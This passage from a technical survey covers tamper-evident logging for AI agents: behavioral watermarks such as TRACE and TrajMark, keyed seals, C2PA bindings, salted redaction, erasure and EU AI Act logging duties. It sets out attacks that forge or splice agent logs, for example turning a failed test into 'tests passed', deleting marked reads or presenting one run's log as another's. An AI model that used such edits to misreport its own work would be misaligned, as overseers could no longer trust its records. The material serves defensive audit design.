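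*TRACE* replies that its tally channel resists rewriting by construction, since rewriting doesn't change the number of records. This holds only because *TRACE* defines rewriting as an edit that neither adds nor removes records. An attacker who can add or remove records can change the tally too. Outside evidence of what the agent did could stop such an attacker. If a verifier rejects any log that contradicts this evidence, the attacker can make far fewer changes, and may be unable to produce an unmarked log that the verifier accepts.

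*TRACE* also calculates how many choices an attacker must disturb to hide the selection channel. In a long log where every choice is as open as the one in the worked example, the attacker must disturb about a third of the choices. This assumes that the attacker selects which choices to disturb without regard to what the agent chose. An attacker who starts with the agent's least likely choices can succeed by disturbing fewer, because these carry the most signal, but *TRACE* does not establish how many would be enough.

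### The mark on a false test result

Changing "failed" to "passed" in the test output does not change either of *TRACE*'s scores, because the selection channel uses only action names and the tally channel only counts records. A verifier with enough logs to detect the mark would still conclude that the logs are "ours".

Attribution can also survive larger changes. Rahaman and colleagues replaced 30% of the actions in marked ALFWorld logs, and the verifier still recovered the owner's identifier from all ten batches of five. It also did so when they inserted extra steps amounting to 20% of each log. They state that attribution means a log contains steps from the owner's agent, not that every action in it is authentic. An owner who confirms a log as its own on this evidence may therefore appear to vouch for actions its agent never took.

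A weak or missing mark doesn't prove tampering either. The log may be too short, the agent may have had few real choices, or another agent may have done the work. Replacing the logged actions produces a strongly negative selection score, but so can checking unaltered logs with the wrong key. *TRACE* reports an average score of −4.5 for such checks on the standard ALFWorld tasks, lower than the −3.5 that the heaviest rewriting produced on ToolBench.

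## Robust and fragile marks on the same record

A watermark that can still identify the owner's log after many edits can miss a small change to it. Suppose a log contains 100 marked choices, and a detector counts how many agree with the key. About 50 would agree in an unmarked log. If someone replaced 40 of the marked choices at random, about 80 would still agree, so a threshold of 70 would identify the log as the owner's. The same threshold would miss a single replaced choice, because it lowers the count by at most one.

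A second threshold at 100 would catch some small edits without giving up attribution. But half of all replacement choices match the key by chance, and the total doesn't show where the log changed. Separate counts for different parts of the log would help locate edits, but Lin and colleagues describe a tradeoff with this approach for images. A robust mark needs a long stretch of content for reliable detection, and a longer stretch makes it harder to locate an edit.

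The alternative is to use two marks. Lin and colleagues mention putting a robust mark for ownership into an image and then adding a fragile one for authentication. The robust mark goes in first because adding it last would break the fragile one. Later compression still destroys the fragile mark.

### Counterfeits made from genuine blocks

A fragile watermark can locate edits by hiding a keyed check code in each block of an image. If each code depends only on its own block, a genuine block stays valid wherever someone puts it. *Counterfeiting attacks on oblivious block-wise independent invisible watermarking schemes* (Holliman and Memon, 2000) showed that an attacker can use this weakness to forge a watermark into another image without the key. The attacker replaces each part of that image with the most similar block from a collection of marked images, so every block in the counterfeit passes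 the check.

A log with a separate MAC on each entry has the same weakness. Someone could replace the coding agent's failed test with a validly tagged "tests passed" entry from another run. To prevent this, the MAC has to cover both the entry's position and something specific to the run, such as a unique run number. The position alone isn't enough because the other run may have tested its code at the same step.

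### Hard and soft bindings

C2PA, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, publishes a standard for recording the origin and editing history of photographs, video and other media. The history is in a manifest, a signed block of metadata that usually travels inside the file. The standard links the manifest to the content in two ways:

- A hard binding is a hash of the file's bytes, normally leaving out the part that holds the manifest. It shows that the manifest belongs to this file and that the file has not changed.
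- A soft binding is an invisible watermark, or a fingerprint computed from the content itself instead of the file's bytes. It can still match after someone resizes or compresses the image.

A standard manifest has exactly one hard binding and may have any number of soft ones. The standard forbids using a soft binding as a hard one. According to early C2PA guidance, soft bindings are open to collision attacks, in which different content produces the same match. The standard also covers plain text, where software can hide the manifest in characters that don't display, so in principle a log exported as text could carry one.

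Many websites strip metadata from uploaded images, which removes the manifest and its hard binding. Under C2PA, the viewer's software then reads the watermark and uses it to look up a stored copy of the manifest. Adobe's *CAI Soft binding resolution API* describes a working service that does this. The recovered manifest gives the history of the original photograph, but its hash won't match a copy that the website has compressed, so it can't show that the copy is otherwise unaltered.

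The lookup can also expose a false manifest. If an attacker replaces the manifest but leaves the watermark, the viewer can recover the original manifest and compare the two. If the attacker also destroys the watermark and embeds a new one, the lookup returns the attacker's manifest, and only the signer's name reveals the substitution. An attacker could also copy a watermark from one image to another. To defend against this, C2PA suggests storing a fingerprint of the original image in the manifest and comparing it with the image being checked.

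### Valid marks that contradict each other

Even when both marks are present, a viewer who checks only one can be misled. In *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking*, Nemecek, He and colleagues (2026) generated 500 images with an AI model and gave each a watermark identifying it as AI-generated. They then signed the images with manifests that described an edit in a photo program and left out the AI origin. They did not need to forge a signature, because C2PA does not require signers to disclose that AI made an image. A public verification website described one of the images as human-edited and warned only that it did not recognize the issuer of the researchers' homemade certificate.

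Their remedy is to check both marks and flag any image that has an AI watermark but a manifest that doesn't mention AI. The combined check correctly classified all 3,500 test images, including 1,500 that the researchers had compressed, cropped or put through a simulated screenshot. However, they tested only one watermark, and it was particularly robust. At least 90% of its bits were readable in every image, and detection needed only 75%. The test also included no images with a valid manifest and no watermark, the combination expected in an honestly signed photograph.

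The check also doesn't show which mark is wrong. Someone who copied an AI watermark onto a real photograph would produce the same contradiction. The equivalent in an agent log would be one company's signature alongside a behavioral mark from another company's agent. This might happen if a reseller signed the logs of an agent it had licensed. A verifier who checked only the signature would attribute the agent to the reseller.

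### A six-bit label in the agent's reads

TrajMark, which Zeng and colleagues published in September 2026, puts both marks into a coding agent's visible actions. A wrapper around the agent adds them during the run. A verifier with the same secret key can check them without a signature or any other data stored beside the log.

The robust mark encodes a six-bit label, which can distinguish 64 owners or deployments. The wrapper writes the label by changing how the agent reads files and directories. Each kind of read has two nearly equivalent versions, such as opening a whole file or only a range of lines. In one published log, the agent asked to open a file called reproduce.py, and the wrapper printed its first 40 lines instead.

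When the agent first reads a file with a given name during a run, the key selects that name for marking with probability 0.30. For each selected file f, the wrapper computes

j_f = ⟨a_f, w⟩ ⊕ r_f

Here w is the label, and a_f is a six-bit pattern derived from the file name using the key. As in *AgentMark*, ⟨a_f, w⟩ is 0 if the label bits selected by a_f contain an even number of ones, and 1 if they contain an odd number. The wrapper then adds a keyed bit r_f to hide the result from outsiders, where ⊕ means addition in which 1 + 1 = 0. The wrapper uses one version of the read if j_f is 0 and the other if j_f is 1.

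For example, suppose the label is 110010 and the pattern for a file is 100110, which selects bits 1, 4 and 5. Those bits are 1, 0 and 1. The number of ones is even, so the first term is 0. If r_f is 1, then j_f is 1, and the wrapper has the agent read the whole file. The verifier sees this choice, removes r_f, and learns that bits 1, 4 and 5 of the label contain an even number of ones.

Six independent equations of this kind determine the label, but six random patterns are independent only about 32% of the time. The verifier requires at least ten marked file names whose patterns together determine all six bits, and a single label that fits best. If there are exactly ten, all ten must match the owner's claimed label. With the wrong key, all ten would match at most about once in 1,024 checks. When there is too little evidence, the verifier abstains.

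The key selects only 30% of file names, so the verifier needs about 33 different names on average to find ten marked ones, and usually has to pool several logs. The equations depend on file names rather than positions, so inserting unrelated steps does not disturb them, but renaming the files in the log would.

### Seals made of extra reads

The fragile mark consists of extra read-only actions called seals. The twelve types include listing a directory, searching for a name and printing the end of a file. A seal's type encodes a check on the part of the log before it.

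To place the seals, the wrapper divides the log into segments. It treats edits, refactorings, test runs and attempts to reproduce a bug as critical actions, and it ends a segment when a critical action follows a noncritical one. After segment k, it computes a digest and uses the remainder after division by 12 to choose the seal's type:

d_k = MAC(K, k, s_(k−1), segment k)

s_k = d_k mod 12

The MAC covers the segment's number, the previous seal's type and a summary of the segment. The summary counts the reads of each type and lists the critical actions in order, with the kind and file of each. After every two segments, the wrapper adds a pair seal computed from both full digests and both seal types. At the end of the run, a closing seal covers the remaining actions and all earlier segments and seals.

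The coding agent's five-entry log would get two seals:

| Action | Place in the scheme |
|---|---|
| Read the file | Segment 1 |
| Edit the file | Ends segment 1 |
| **Extra read** | Seal for segment 1 |
| Run the tests | Closing segment |
| Edit the file again | Closing segment |
| Submit | Closing segment |
| **Extra read** | Closing seal |

The second edit does not end a segment, because it directly follows another critical action. A log with m completed segments gets m segment seals, one pair seal for every two segments, and one closing seal. Six segments therefore add 6 + 3 + 1 = 10 actions.

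If someone without the key changes a segment, its digest changes, but the new digest has about a 1 in 12 chance of giving the same seal type. The pair seal depends on the full digest, so it can still expose the change when the segment's own seal happens to match. The chance that both match is about 1/12 × 1/12 = 1/144, or 0.7%. For a 256-bit hash, the corresponding chance is 1 in 2^256, which is negligible.

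The seals are much weaker than a hash because a choice among twelve types conveys only about 3.6 bits. Encoding a 256-bit hash this way would take 72 extra reads. The 1/144 figure assumes that the editor has one attempt and gets no feedback. An editor who could submit altered logs to the verifier would need about 144 attempts on average to get one past both checks.

The failed test run in the example is less protected because it is in the closing segment, which has no pair seal. If someone deleted it, only the closing seal could expose the deletion. Zeng and colleagues don't prove a detection rate for that seal, but it also has only twelve types, so it would miss roughly one such deletion in twelve.

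### How the verifier replays a log

The verifier starts at the first action and applies the same rules as the wrapper to work out each seal's expected position and type. If the action at an expected position is missing or has the wrong type, the verifier raises an alarm. A failed segment seal points to one segment, a failed pair seal to two, and a failed closing seal to the end of the log or a break in the sequence of seals. The verifier ignores the seals when recovering the owner's label.

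The verifier calculates each seal using the previous seal's type as it appears in the log, so a changed segment doesn't make every later seal fail. If someone deletes a seal, the next action moves into its position and usually triggers an alarm. An alarm doesn't prove tampering, because a failed command or the wrong key can also cause one.

### Results with three coding agents

Zeng and colleagues tested three agent frameworks with three language models. Each combination attempted three sets of 50 tasks, giving 27 groups of 50 logs. The verifier recovered the correct label from all 27 groups. Every group had the same label, so the test doesn't show directly that other labels work equally well, though in theory they should because the bits are keyed.

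The label also usually survived random damage. When the researchers inserted, deleted or replaced 20% of the actions, the verifier recovered it in at least 96.3% of trials for every model and type of damage. At 50%, the lowest rate was 76.5%. Targeted deletion removed the label more effectively. When an attacker knew which reads carried the mark and deleted 20% of them, the label was still recoverable in 23 of the 27 groups. That fell to 10 groups at 30% deletion and one at 50%.

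Zeng and colleagues tested the seals by altering each eligible place in the logs, one at a time. The seals detected 95.5% to 100% of these edits, depending on the framework and model. These rates exclude alarms that the unaltered log also triggered. A real verifier has no unaltered copy for comparison, and the researchers do not report how often unaltered logs trigger alarms.

When the researchers changed one action at random, the verifier reported a region containing it 95.8% of the time. The median region was 15 actions long, more than a third of the average log, which had about 41 actions. An investigator would still have to search that region for the edit, whereas a hash for each entry would show which one had changed.

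Detection was weakest in OpenHands, one of the three frameworks. When half of the actions were deleted, the seals detected only 84.8% of the altered logs in its worst combination, compared with at least 99.4% in the other two frameworks. Many OpenHands runs ended without triggering the closing seal. With two of the three models, fewer than half of the logs with any seals had a closing one. Without a closing seal, deleting a critical action together with its own seal could leave no evidence of either.

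The marks had no clear effect on the agents' work. Agents with both marks solved 26.9% of tasks on the first submission (Pass@1), compared with 26.3% without marks, over 1,350 attempts each. The rate rose in five of the nine framework and model combinations and fell in four. Agents solved only 18.4% under a comparison scheme, adapted from *AgentMark*, that altered every eligible read, which suggests that marking few reads helps preserve performance. The seals make logs longer, adding an average of seven actions per log, or about 22%, in the SWE-agent framework.

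### What the seals do not protect

The seals protect only the summary of each segment. Without breaking a seal, someone could change the text of a test command so that it appears to cover the whole suite instead of one test, as long as the command still counts as a test run and names the same file. The seals also don't protect tool results, the order of reads within a segment or the names of files the agent only read.

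The label and seals remain valid in a copied log, and they do not tie the log to a particular task, user or version of the code. Someone could therefore present the complete log of a successful run as the record of a different run. An outsider could also add an unmarked log to a batch, so recovering the label from the batch does not prove that every log in it came from the owner.

Zeng and colleagues also exclude splicing between logs, which would work much like Holliman and Memon's attack. A segment's digest depends on its position and the previous seal, but not on a run number. An editor could therefore replace a log's first two segments and their three seals with those from another log made with the same key. If the second segment's seal has the same type in both logs, which happens about one time in 12, only the closing seal can expose the splice. Including a unique run number in every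 digest would prevent this, but the verifier would have to get that number from a trusted source.

Anyone who can check these marks can also forge them, as with any MAC, so no change to the seals would protect against a dishonest key holder.

### Where a signed log is the better choice

Zeng and colleagues recommend a signed or hash-chained log when its signatures or hashes can stay with it until someone checks them. They designed TrajMark for cases where only the readable list of actions survives. Their examples include published datasets, benchmark leaderboards, excerpts in papers, and logs that another company's software has displayed in a new format.

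The seals are of doubtful use for excerpts, because the verifier has to replay a log from its first action. Some of the other cases may not need seals. In OpenDev, the third framework tested, the wrapper prints a 64-bit keyed tag in the text of each seal's command, and a log format that preserves this text could preserve a full signature there. The seals are therefore most useful when another program has reduced the log to action types and file names, because that would remove any signature in the text.

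The robust mark is more widely useful because it adds no actions and can accompany a signed log as a backup. But it has only 64 possible labels, so it can't point to a particular log's stored original the way the watermark in a C2PA image can point to the image's.

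## Records that must change: reformatting, redaction and erasure

A log's owner has good reason to make some of the changes that break a hash. Five such changes are common in agent logs, and each needs a different remedy.

| Legitimate change | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Reformatting | A database returns the fields in a different order | Hash a canonical form |
| New log schema | Developers extend the hash to cover more fields | Store a version with each entry |
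| Redaction | The operator hides an access token from an auditor | Hash each field separately with a random salt |
| Erasure | A customer asks the company to delete an email address | Encrypt the text and destroy its key |
| Summary | The harness condenses 200 entries into a paragraph | Keep the original and link to it |

### One byte sequence for each record

The canonical form in Sharif's draft comes from *JSON Canonicalization Scheme (JCS)* by Rundgren, Jordan and Erdtman (2020). To produce it, a program removes the whitespace between elements, sorts the fields of every object by name, and writes each number in one fixed way. It leaves lists in their original order. Consider two versions of the same log entry:

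`{"tool": "run_tests", "seconds": 4.50, "result": "failed"}`

`{"result":"failed","seconds":4.5,"tool":"run_tests"}`

The second is already in canonical form, and conversion makes the first identical to it. The verifier repeats the conversion before hashing, so the log can stay in whatever layout the software uses.

Rundgren and colleagues' scheme requires every number to fit a standard floating-point format, which is exact for all integers only up to 9,007,199,254,740,991. A log with larger event numbers should store them as text. Otherwise, a program may round 9007199254740993 to 9007199254740992, and someone could swap one event number for the other without changing the hash. The scheme also leaves the characters in text unchanged. Unicode can represent "é" as one character or as an "e" followed by an accent, so a program that converts one into the other breaks the hash, even though the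 text looks the same to a reader.

CBOR, the binary format in Bindschaedler and colleagues' recorder, has rules for a canonical encoding but leaves some decisions to each application. Bormann (2025), in *CBOR Common Deterministic Encoding (CDE)*, argues that this makes it harder for general-purpose software to offer the encoding, and proposes a common version. Until developers adopt a common version, two companies that exchange CBOR logs need to agree on those decisions.

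A canonical form can't help when a record leaves the log as a picture, such as a screenshot pasted into a support ticket. Kodathala's gateway, aiAuthZ, therefore issues a QR code as a receipt for each user message it accepts. The code contains a MAC over the user ID, message ID and message hash. In 25 trials each of compression, resizing, cropping and screenshots, the code verified 92% to 100% of the time. A signature over the image file failed every time, and three invisible watermarks failed on all the screenshots and crops. But the receipt doesn't authenticate any text pictured beside it, so someone still has to check that the text is the message the MAC covers.

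### When the hashed fields change

The documentation of *waxseal*, an open-source logging library for agents, describes an unnamed production system whose developers added fields to the hash without recording which entries used the old set of fields. Every old entry then failed verification, which looked like mass tampering.

Developers can't always avoid the problem by leaving fields out of the message authentication code (MAC). TYPO3's *Audit hash payload covers forensic fields* (2026) concerns the audit log of a vault for passwords and other secrets. The MAC on each entry covered who did what to which secret and when, but not whether the attempt succeeded. An attacker with write access to the database could change a denied access to a successful one, erase the error message or alter the IP address, and the chain would still verify.

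The developers extended the MAC to eight more fields. Each entry stores a version number, and the verifier applies the rule for that version, so old and new entries can share one chain. Old entries keep only their original protection. A migration tool can upgrade them, but it computes the new MAC from their current values, including any that someone has already altered.

Version numbers can also help an attacker. The oldest version in TYPO3's log is a plain SHA-256 hash, which requires no key. If the verifier trusts the stored number, an attacker could edit an entry, relabel it and every later entry as the oldest version, and recompute their hashes. To prevent this, the verifier needs to know from another source where each version began. *NovaFabric* similarly requires the verifier to choose the signature algorithm in advance instead of accepting the one listed in the record.

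*waxseal* computes its version label by hashing a description of the header fields, so developers can't change the fields and forget to change the label. It hashes the rest of the entry as one block of bytes, so new fields there don't need a new rule. When the verifier finds an unknown label, it reports the entry as unverifiable rather than as tampered with, which avoids false alarms after a company returns to an older version of its software. But someone who edits an entry could give it an unknown label to avoid a mismatch, so the operator still has to investigate these reports.

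### Removing secrets before hashing

If the harness removes a password before hashing an entry, nobody has to invalidate the hash later by deleting the password. *waxseal* can substitute a marker for text that matches known patterns before it writes anything to disk. But a scanner finds only the kinds of secret it has rules for.

*NovaFabric* adds a redaction attestation, a record of what its scanner did. For each secret found, the attestation records the location and whether the software masked, hashed or dropped the value. These entries form a hash chain, so an auditor can detect later changes to them without learning the secrets. A run with a missing or failed attestation can't be exported unless someone overrides the block, and the system logs the override.

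The attestation doesn't prove that the scanner found everything. If a password is in a place the rules don't cover, the log can still contain it despite having a valid signature and a consistent attestation. The attestation therefore names the scanner, the version of its rules and the locations it searched. In *NovaFabric*'s tests, a repaired set of rules removed all 14 types of planted credential and left all nine decoys alone. This result is encouraging, but the tests covered only known types of credential.

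### Showing some fields and hiding others

Sometimes the operator needs to keep a value but hide it from an outsider. The harness can prepare for this by hashing each field separately with a random number called a salt:

d = H(salt, field name, value)

It then chains the digests instead of the values:

h_i = H(h_(i−1), i, d_1, d_2, …, d_n)

Suppose the operator shows an outside auditor the coding agent's failed test run, but not who requested it or the access token it used:

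| Field | Value | What the auditor receives |
|---|---|---|
| Action | run the tests | Value and salt |
| Result | failed | Value and salt |
| Requested by | maria@example.com | Digest only |
| Access token | a long random string | Digest only |

The auditor computes the digests of the first two fields, combines them with the other two digests, and checks the entry's hash. The check fails if the operator has changed "failed" to "passed".

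Without salts, an outsider could often guess a hidden value. If the operator had hidden the test result, the outsider could hash "passed" and "failed" and see which one matched. The OpenWallet Foundation gives the example of an age between 18 and 100, which takes at most 83 attempts. A computer that tests a million values per second would get through all 10 billion ten-digit phone numbers in less than three hours. A random 128-bit salt makes guessing infeasible because the outsider would have to try 2^128 salts for each possible value. Each field needs its own salt, since revealing one field would also reveal any salt it shared with hidden fields.

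*Selective Disclosure for JSON Web Tokens* (Fett, Yasuda and Campbell, 2025) turned this method into an IETF standard for signed JSON. Its main use is identity documents, where someone might show an address to one company and a birth date to another. The standard encodes each value as a string and hashes that exact string, so it doesn't need a canonical form.

Some choices in Fett and colleagues' standard need adjusting for audit trails. The standard lets the signer decide which fields the holder may hide. As the signer, a harness should make results and approvals permanently visible, or the operator could hide a failed test. The standard also allows decoy digests, which conceal how many fields a document has. In a log, decoys would prevent an auditor from knowing whether the operator was hiding anything.

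A signature over the list of salted digests is a simple redactable signature, one that stays valid after someone removes permitted parts of a document. An ordinary signature over the entry's text fails when a field is missing. With signed digests, the operator can withhold a value and its salt without the signer's help, leaving the digest in place. The operator still can't change or add a value. Some redactable signatures also hide the removal, which would be a drawback in an audit trail because readers need to see the gap.

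A chameleon hash is more permissive, because anyone with its secret key can replace the content of an entry without changing the hash. *NovaFabric* mentions the technique in connection with editing blockchains. In an agent log, it would let the key holder replace "failed" with "passed", which is the kind of change the hash is meant to expose.

### Erasing personal data

Hiding a value from an auditor doesn't erase it, because the operator still has it. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right, with exceptions, to have a company erase their personal data, but deleting the whole entry would break the chain.

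The usual remedy is to encrypt the text of each entry under its own key and chain only a salted digest of the text. To erase an entry, the operator destroys its key and salt, which makes the encrypted text unreadable, even in old backups. The chain still verifies because the digest hasn't changed. The method fails if anyone has kept a copy of the key or the unencrypted text. Bindschaedler and colleagues' recorder also uses a separate key for each event.

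Kodathala's aiAuthZ gateway is designed for the same purpose. Kodathala calls its method crypto-erasure, but it works differently. A single master key encrypts all the sensitive text. When an entry passes its retention date, the gateway deletes the encrypted text, marks the entry as redacted and adds a record of the redaction to the chain. The chain remains valid because it covers digests of the text and the gateway's decisions, which stay in place.

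This removes the text from the live database but not from backups, where the master key can still decrypt it. Destroying that key would make every other entry unreadable too. Kodathala doesn't mention salts, and without them someone could confirm a guess about a short erased message by hashing it. The reasons for the gateway's decisions also remain. One of Kodathala's examples is "path_denied" followed by the file's path, which can contain a person's name.

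### Whether the remaining digest is personal data

European guidance doesn't fully settle whether a digest is still personal data after the original text is deleted. The most relevant document is *Guidelines on processing of personal data through blockchain technologies* (2026), which the European Data Protection Board, a body of EU data protection authorities, finalized in July. The news site PPC Land reports that under the guidelines, even a salted or keyed hash on a blockchain counts as personal data, and a hash without a salt or key is generally too weak for a public chain.

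The board's plain-language summary of the earlier draft, EDPB (2025), is more reassuring. It advises keeping the data off the blockchain and storing only a proof there, such as a hash, and states that the proof alone can't identify anyone once the data is deleted. The law firm Slaughter and May read the draft as taking a similar view of cryptographic commitments, which include some salted hashes, provided that the associated keys are deleted too.

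These positions are compatible if the answer depends on what else survives. Anyone who has the salt can test whether a particular email address produced the digest. Once every copy of the salt and the text is gone, nobody can run that test, and the case for treating the digest as anonymous is much stronger. But in its report on the public consultation (EDPB, 2026), the board rejected requests to recognize specific cryptographic techniques as fully compliant. It also noted that event logs and transaction identifiers may be personal data if they help to identify someone. The board's position could still change, because it is consulting on separate guidelines about anonymization, according to Gornitzky's *EDPB Publishes New Guidance on Blockchain, Anonymisation and Web Scraping for AI* (2026).

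In an agent log, the information stored beside a digest may matter more than the digest. An entry that keeps a user's identifier and the time still shows that this person asked the agent for something, even if the text has been removed. An operator who wants to be able to erase that link later has to hash or encrypt the identifier separately from the start.

Another limit of destroying a key is that the encrypted data stays unreadable only until someone breaks the cipher. PPC Land reports that the board has given this warning about data on blockchains. The operator of a private log can avoid most of this risk by deleting the encrypted text as well as the key. The operator can't delete text from a public blockchain, so should never put encrypted personal data there.

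### Why a tolerance threshold doesn't suit text

Researchers on image watermarking dealt with harmless changes by measuring how much of a mark survives. Lin and colleagues' detector divides a picture into blocks of 16 by 16 pixels and looks for the watermark in each one. It compares the differences between neighboring pixels, since neighboring pixels in a photograph are usually similar and much of the difference between them comes from the watermark. If D is the list of differences in a block and W is the list the watermark would produce, the block's score is

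ρ = (D · W) / √((D · D)(W · W))

The score is near 1 when the two lists match closely and near 0 when they are unrelated. A block passes if its score reaches a threshold, such as 0.1. Compression lowers the scores gradually, while a block pasted from another image has a score near 0 even before compression. The table gives the average scores for one of the researchers' photographs.

| JPEG quality | Unaltered blocks | Altered blocks |
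|---|---|---|
| Uncompressed | 0.56 | 0.07 |
| 90 | 0.55 | 0.06 |
| 70 | 0.33 | 0.04 |
| 50 | 0.23 | 0.02 |
| 30 | 0.13 | 0.01 |

A threshold of 0.1 separates the averages at every level of compression, but individual blocks vary. With that threshold, the detector classified at least 75% of blocks correctly in all four test images under moderate compression. In one example at quality 60, it classified 93% of blocks correctly, but wrongly flagged 4% of the unaltered blocks and missed 17% of the altered ones. Most errors occurred near edges and in textured areas, where neighboring pixels differ for reasons unrelated to the watermark.

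This works because compression changes every block a little, while a forger changes a few blocks completely. Text logs have no such pattern. Reformatting a JSON file can alter thousands of bytes without affecting its meaning, while adding "not" to "the user did approve the deletion" reverses its meaning with only four bytes, including the space. A threshold loose enough to allow the reformatting would also allow the added "not".

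A language model could compare meanings instead. *NovaFabric* has a mode that reruns an agent with a different model and uses a judge model to check whether the new outputs mean the same as the recorded ones. This is useful for testing a model upgrade, but the results can vary between runs, and the judge can make mistakes. An attacker could also try many wordings until one passed.

Logs can still have semi-fragile marks if an exact rule defines which changes are harmless. A hash of the canonical form stays the same when fields are reordered or spacing changes, but changing a word produces a different hash. A signature over salted digests can still be verified when some fields are hidden, but verification fails if a field is altered.

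### Keeping the original behind a summary

A verifier can't check a summary by recomputing it and comparing hashes, because many different paragraphs could fairly summarize the same 200 log entries. A summary is therefore a new record that needs its own mark.

Harnesses often summarize an agent's earlier steps to save space in the model's input, a process called compaction. To keep the history verifiable, the harness can leave the original entries in storage and add the summary to the log as a new signed entry. That entry should contain the summary, the numbers of the first and last entries it covers, the hash of the last one, and the name of the model that wrote the summary. *NovaFabric* similarly handles a rerun by creating a new record that points to the original run instead of overwriting it.

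A reader can follow the link, verify the original entries and compare them with the summary. The signature proves which entries the summary is supposed to cover, but not that the summary describes them fairly. For the coding agent's five entries, "edited the file, ran the tests and submitted the fix" would be literally accurate but would omit that the tests failed. If the operator has deleted the originals, nobody can check the summary unless a copy turns up later, which the hash can still authenticate.

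Summaries also complicate erasure. If a customer's name appears in both an original entry and its summary, destroying the entry's key leaves the name readable in the summary. The operator can use the links to find every summary that covers the erased entry. Each summary also needs its own key, so that the operator can erase the summary and write a new one without the name.

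## Agent action logs under law and draft standards

An operator can build a hash chain that survives redaction and erasure, but European law doesn't require one. The EU's 2024 AI Act requires companies to keep logs of certain AI systems, but not to add any mark that would expose later changes to the logs. The Act does require marks on the text, images, audio and video that AI systems generate, and these marks should be robust. So when an agent sends an email, the marking rule applies to the email's text but not to the record of sending it.

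### What the log must cover

The logging duties apply only to systems that the Act classifies as high-risk. Annex III lists high-risk uses, such as remote biometric identification and the screening of job applicants. Annex I covers AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Whether an agent is high-risk depends on its use or the product it is part of, so many agents will have no such duty.

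The European Commission's *Article 12* requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The log must cover events that help people identify risks and substantial modifications, monitor the system after release, and supervise its operation. The article doesn't mention tool calls, their arguments or approvals. It specifies fields only for remote biometric identification: the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who checked the result.

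Both the provider, which develops the system and puts it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it, may have to keep logs. activeMind.legal's *Article 19* reproduces the rule for providers, and the European Commission's *Article 26* contains a matching one for deployers. Each must keep the logs it controls for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise. Financial institutions keep them with the records that financial law requires.

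Six months is short for a dispute, since a company that keeps logs only for the minimum period could delete its March log in October. The duty also covers only logs that the high-risk system itself generates. A mail gateway's delivery log could reveal an email that the harness didn't record, but these articles don't appear to require anyone to keep that log.

### No duty to seal the log

None of these provisions mentions integrity, hashes, signatures or tamper evidence. A text file that any employee can edit could satisfy them if it recorded the relevant events and the company kept it long enough. Sharif states in the Agent Audit Trail draft that Article 12(2) requires logging to conform to recognized standards, but the official text contains no such requirement.

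Other parts of the Act give companies indirect reasons to protect their logs. Article 15 sets separate cybersecurity requirements, which may lead a provider to guard its logs against intruders. The EU's AI Office also directly supervises some systems, including many whose developer also made the underlying model. Under a 2026 amendment (available on EUR-Lex), the office can order a company to retain data and can fine it for supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information.

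A company that hands over an edited log therefore risks a fine, but the AI Office would first have to discover the edit. An outside checkpoint would expose the edit and would also help an honest company show that it had changed nothing.

### When the logging duties start

These rules were originally due to apply to Annex III uses from 2 August 2026 and to Annex I products a year later. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the dates to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and 2 August 2028 for Annex I products. Its recitals cite delays in preparing standards and setting up national authorities as the reason. The amendment did not change Article 12's wording, as the updated copy in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* shows.

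A high-risk system that is on the market before its start date has to meet the duties only if its design later changes significantly. The same exemption covers later units of the same type and model. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed.

A company might keep the same agent harness for years while replacing the language model several times, and the regulation doesn't settle whether a new model counts as a significant design change. If a new model doesn't count, this exemption could let an agent released in November 2027 run for years without a legal duty to keep a log.

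The Commission may also limit the logging duties for some Annex I products where product law already gives equivalent protection. It has until 2 August 2027 to specify which systems and requirements this covers.

### Marks on generated content

The marking duty in Article 50(2) applies whether or not a system is high-risk. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), providers of systems that generate audio, images, video or text must mark the output in a machine-readable format so that others can detect that AI generated or manipulated it. The duty has applied to new systems since 2 August 2026 and to older ones since 2 December 2026, a year before the first logging duties. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover.

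The European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, published on 10 June 2026, sets out how providers can comply. It describes marking methods that should be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, as far as technically feasible. According to CEPIC's *European AI Office releases Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, the code has providers use both digitally signed metadata and an imperceptible watermark.

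The signed metadata is a fragile mark. The news media standards body IPTC (2026) quotes the code's requirement that providers sign and timestamp the information "in a secure and tamper-evident manner", and concludes that only C2PA's technology meets the criteria. The watermark is meant to survive if the metadata is lost.

The code therefore calls for tamper evidence on generated pictures, but the Act doesn't require it for the logs of high-risk agents. An optional measure in the code mentions "logging", but the term there refers to a registry for recognizing generated content, not a record of an agent's actions.

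According to the recitals of the 2026 regulation, codes like this one don't create a presumption of conformity, so a provider that follows the code may still have to show that its marks satisfy Article 50(2). The European Commission (2026) also prepared guidelines on Article 50. It moved to approve their content in July, with formal adoption to follow once the translations were ready.

### Two logging standards

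A technical standard could still create a duty to seal logs. When the EU lists a harmonized European standard in its Official Journal, authorities presume that a provider following it meets the legal requirements it covers. The draft prEN 18229-1, from the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, could gain this status for logging. Zhao and colleagues found it marked "Under Approval" on 29 September 2026.

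ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard on logging for AI systems, was also close to completion. On 28 August 2026 it reached stage 50.20, which normally marks the start of the vote on the final draft. An international standard doesn't create the same legal presumption unless the EU adopts it as a harmonized standard.

Zhao and colleagues could not read either text. The public entries they cite list each standard's title and stage, but not whether it requires hashes, signatures or outside checkpoints. Sharif maps the Agent Audit Trail format to both standards, but a buyer would need the final texts to check that mapping. Until those texts are available, a buyer can learn very little about tamper evidence from a vendor's statement that its logs meet "the coming standards".

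### The AIMS draft and the missing recipient

The draft AI Identity Management System (AIMS) is more explicit. An IETF working group issued it in September 2026, so it has more standing than Sharif's individual draft, but it is still a work in progress and creates no legal duty. AIMS builds on OAuth, a widely used system in which an authorization server gives software limited permissions, called grants.

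Zhao and colleagues quote the draft's rule that "Audit records MUST be tamper-evident". The records must also allow an investigator to reconstruct what the agent did and what authorization it had. But the seven fields AIMS requires at minimum include the requested action without the arguments that determine its effect. A log could therefore record that the agent called an email tool but not who received the message.

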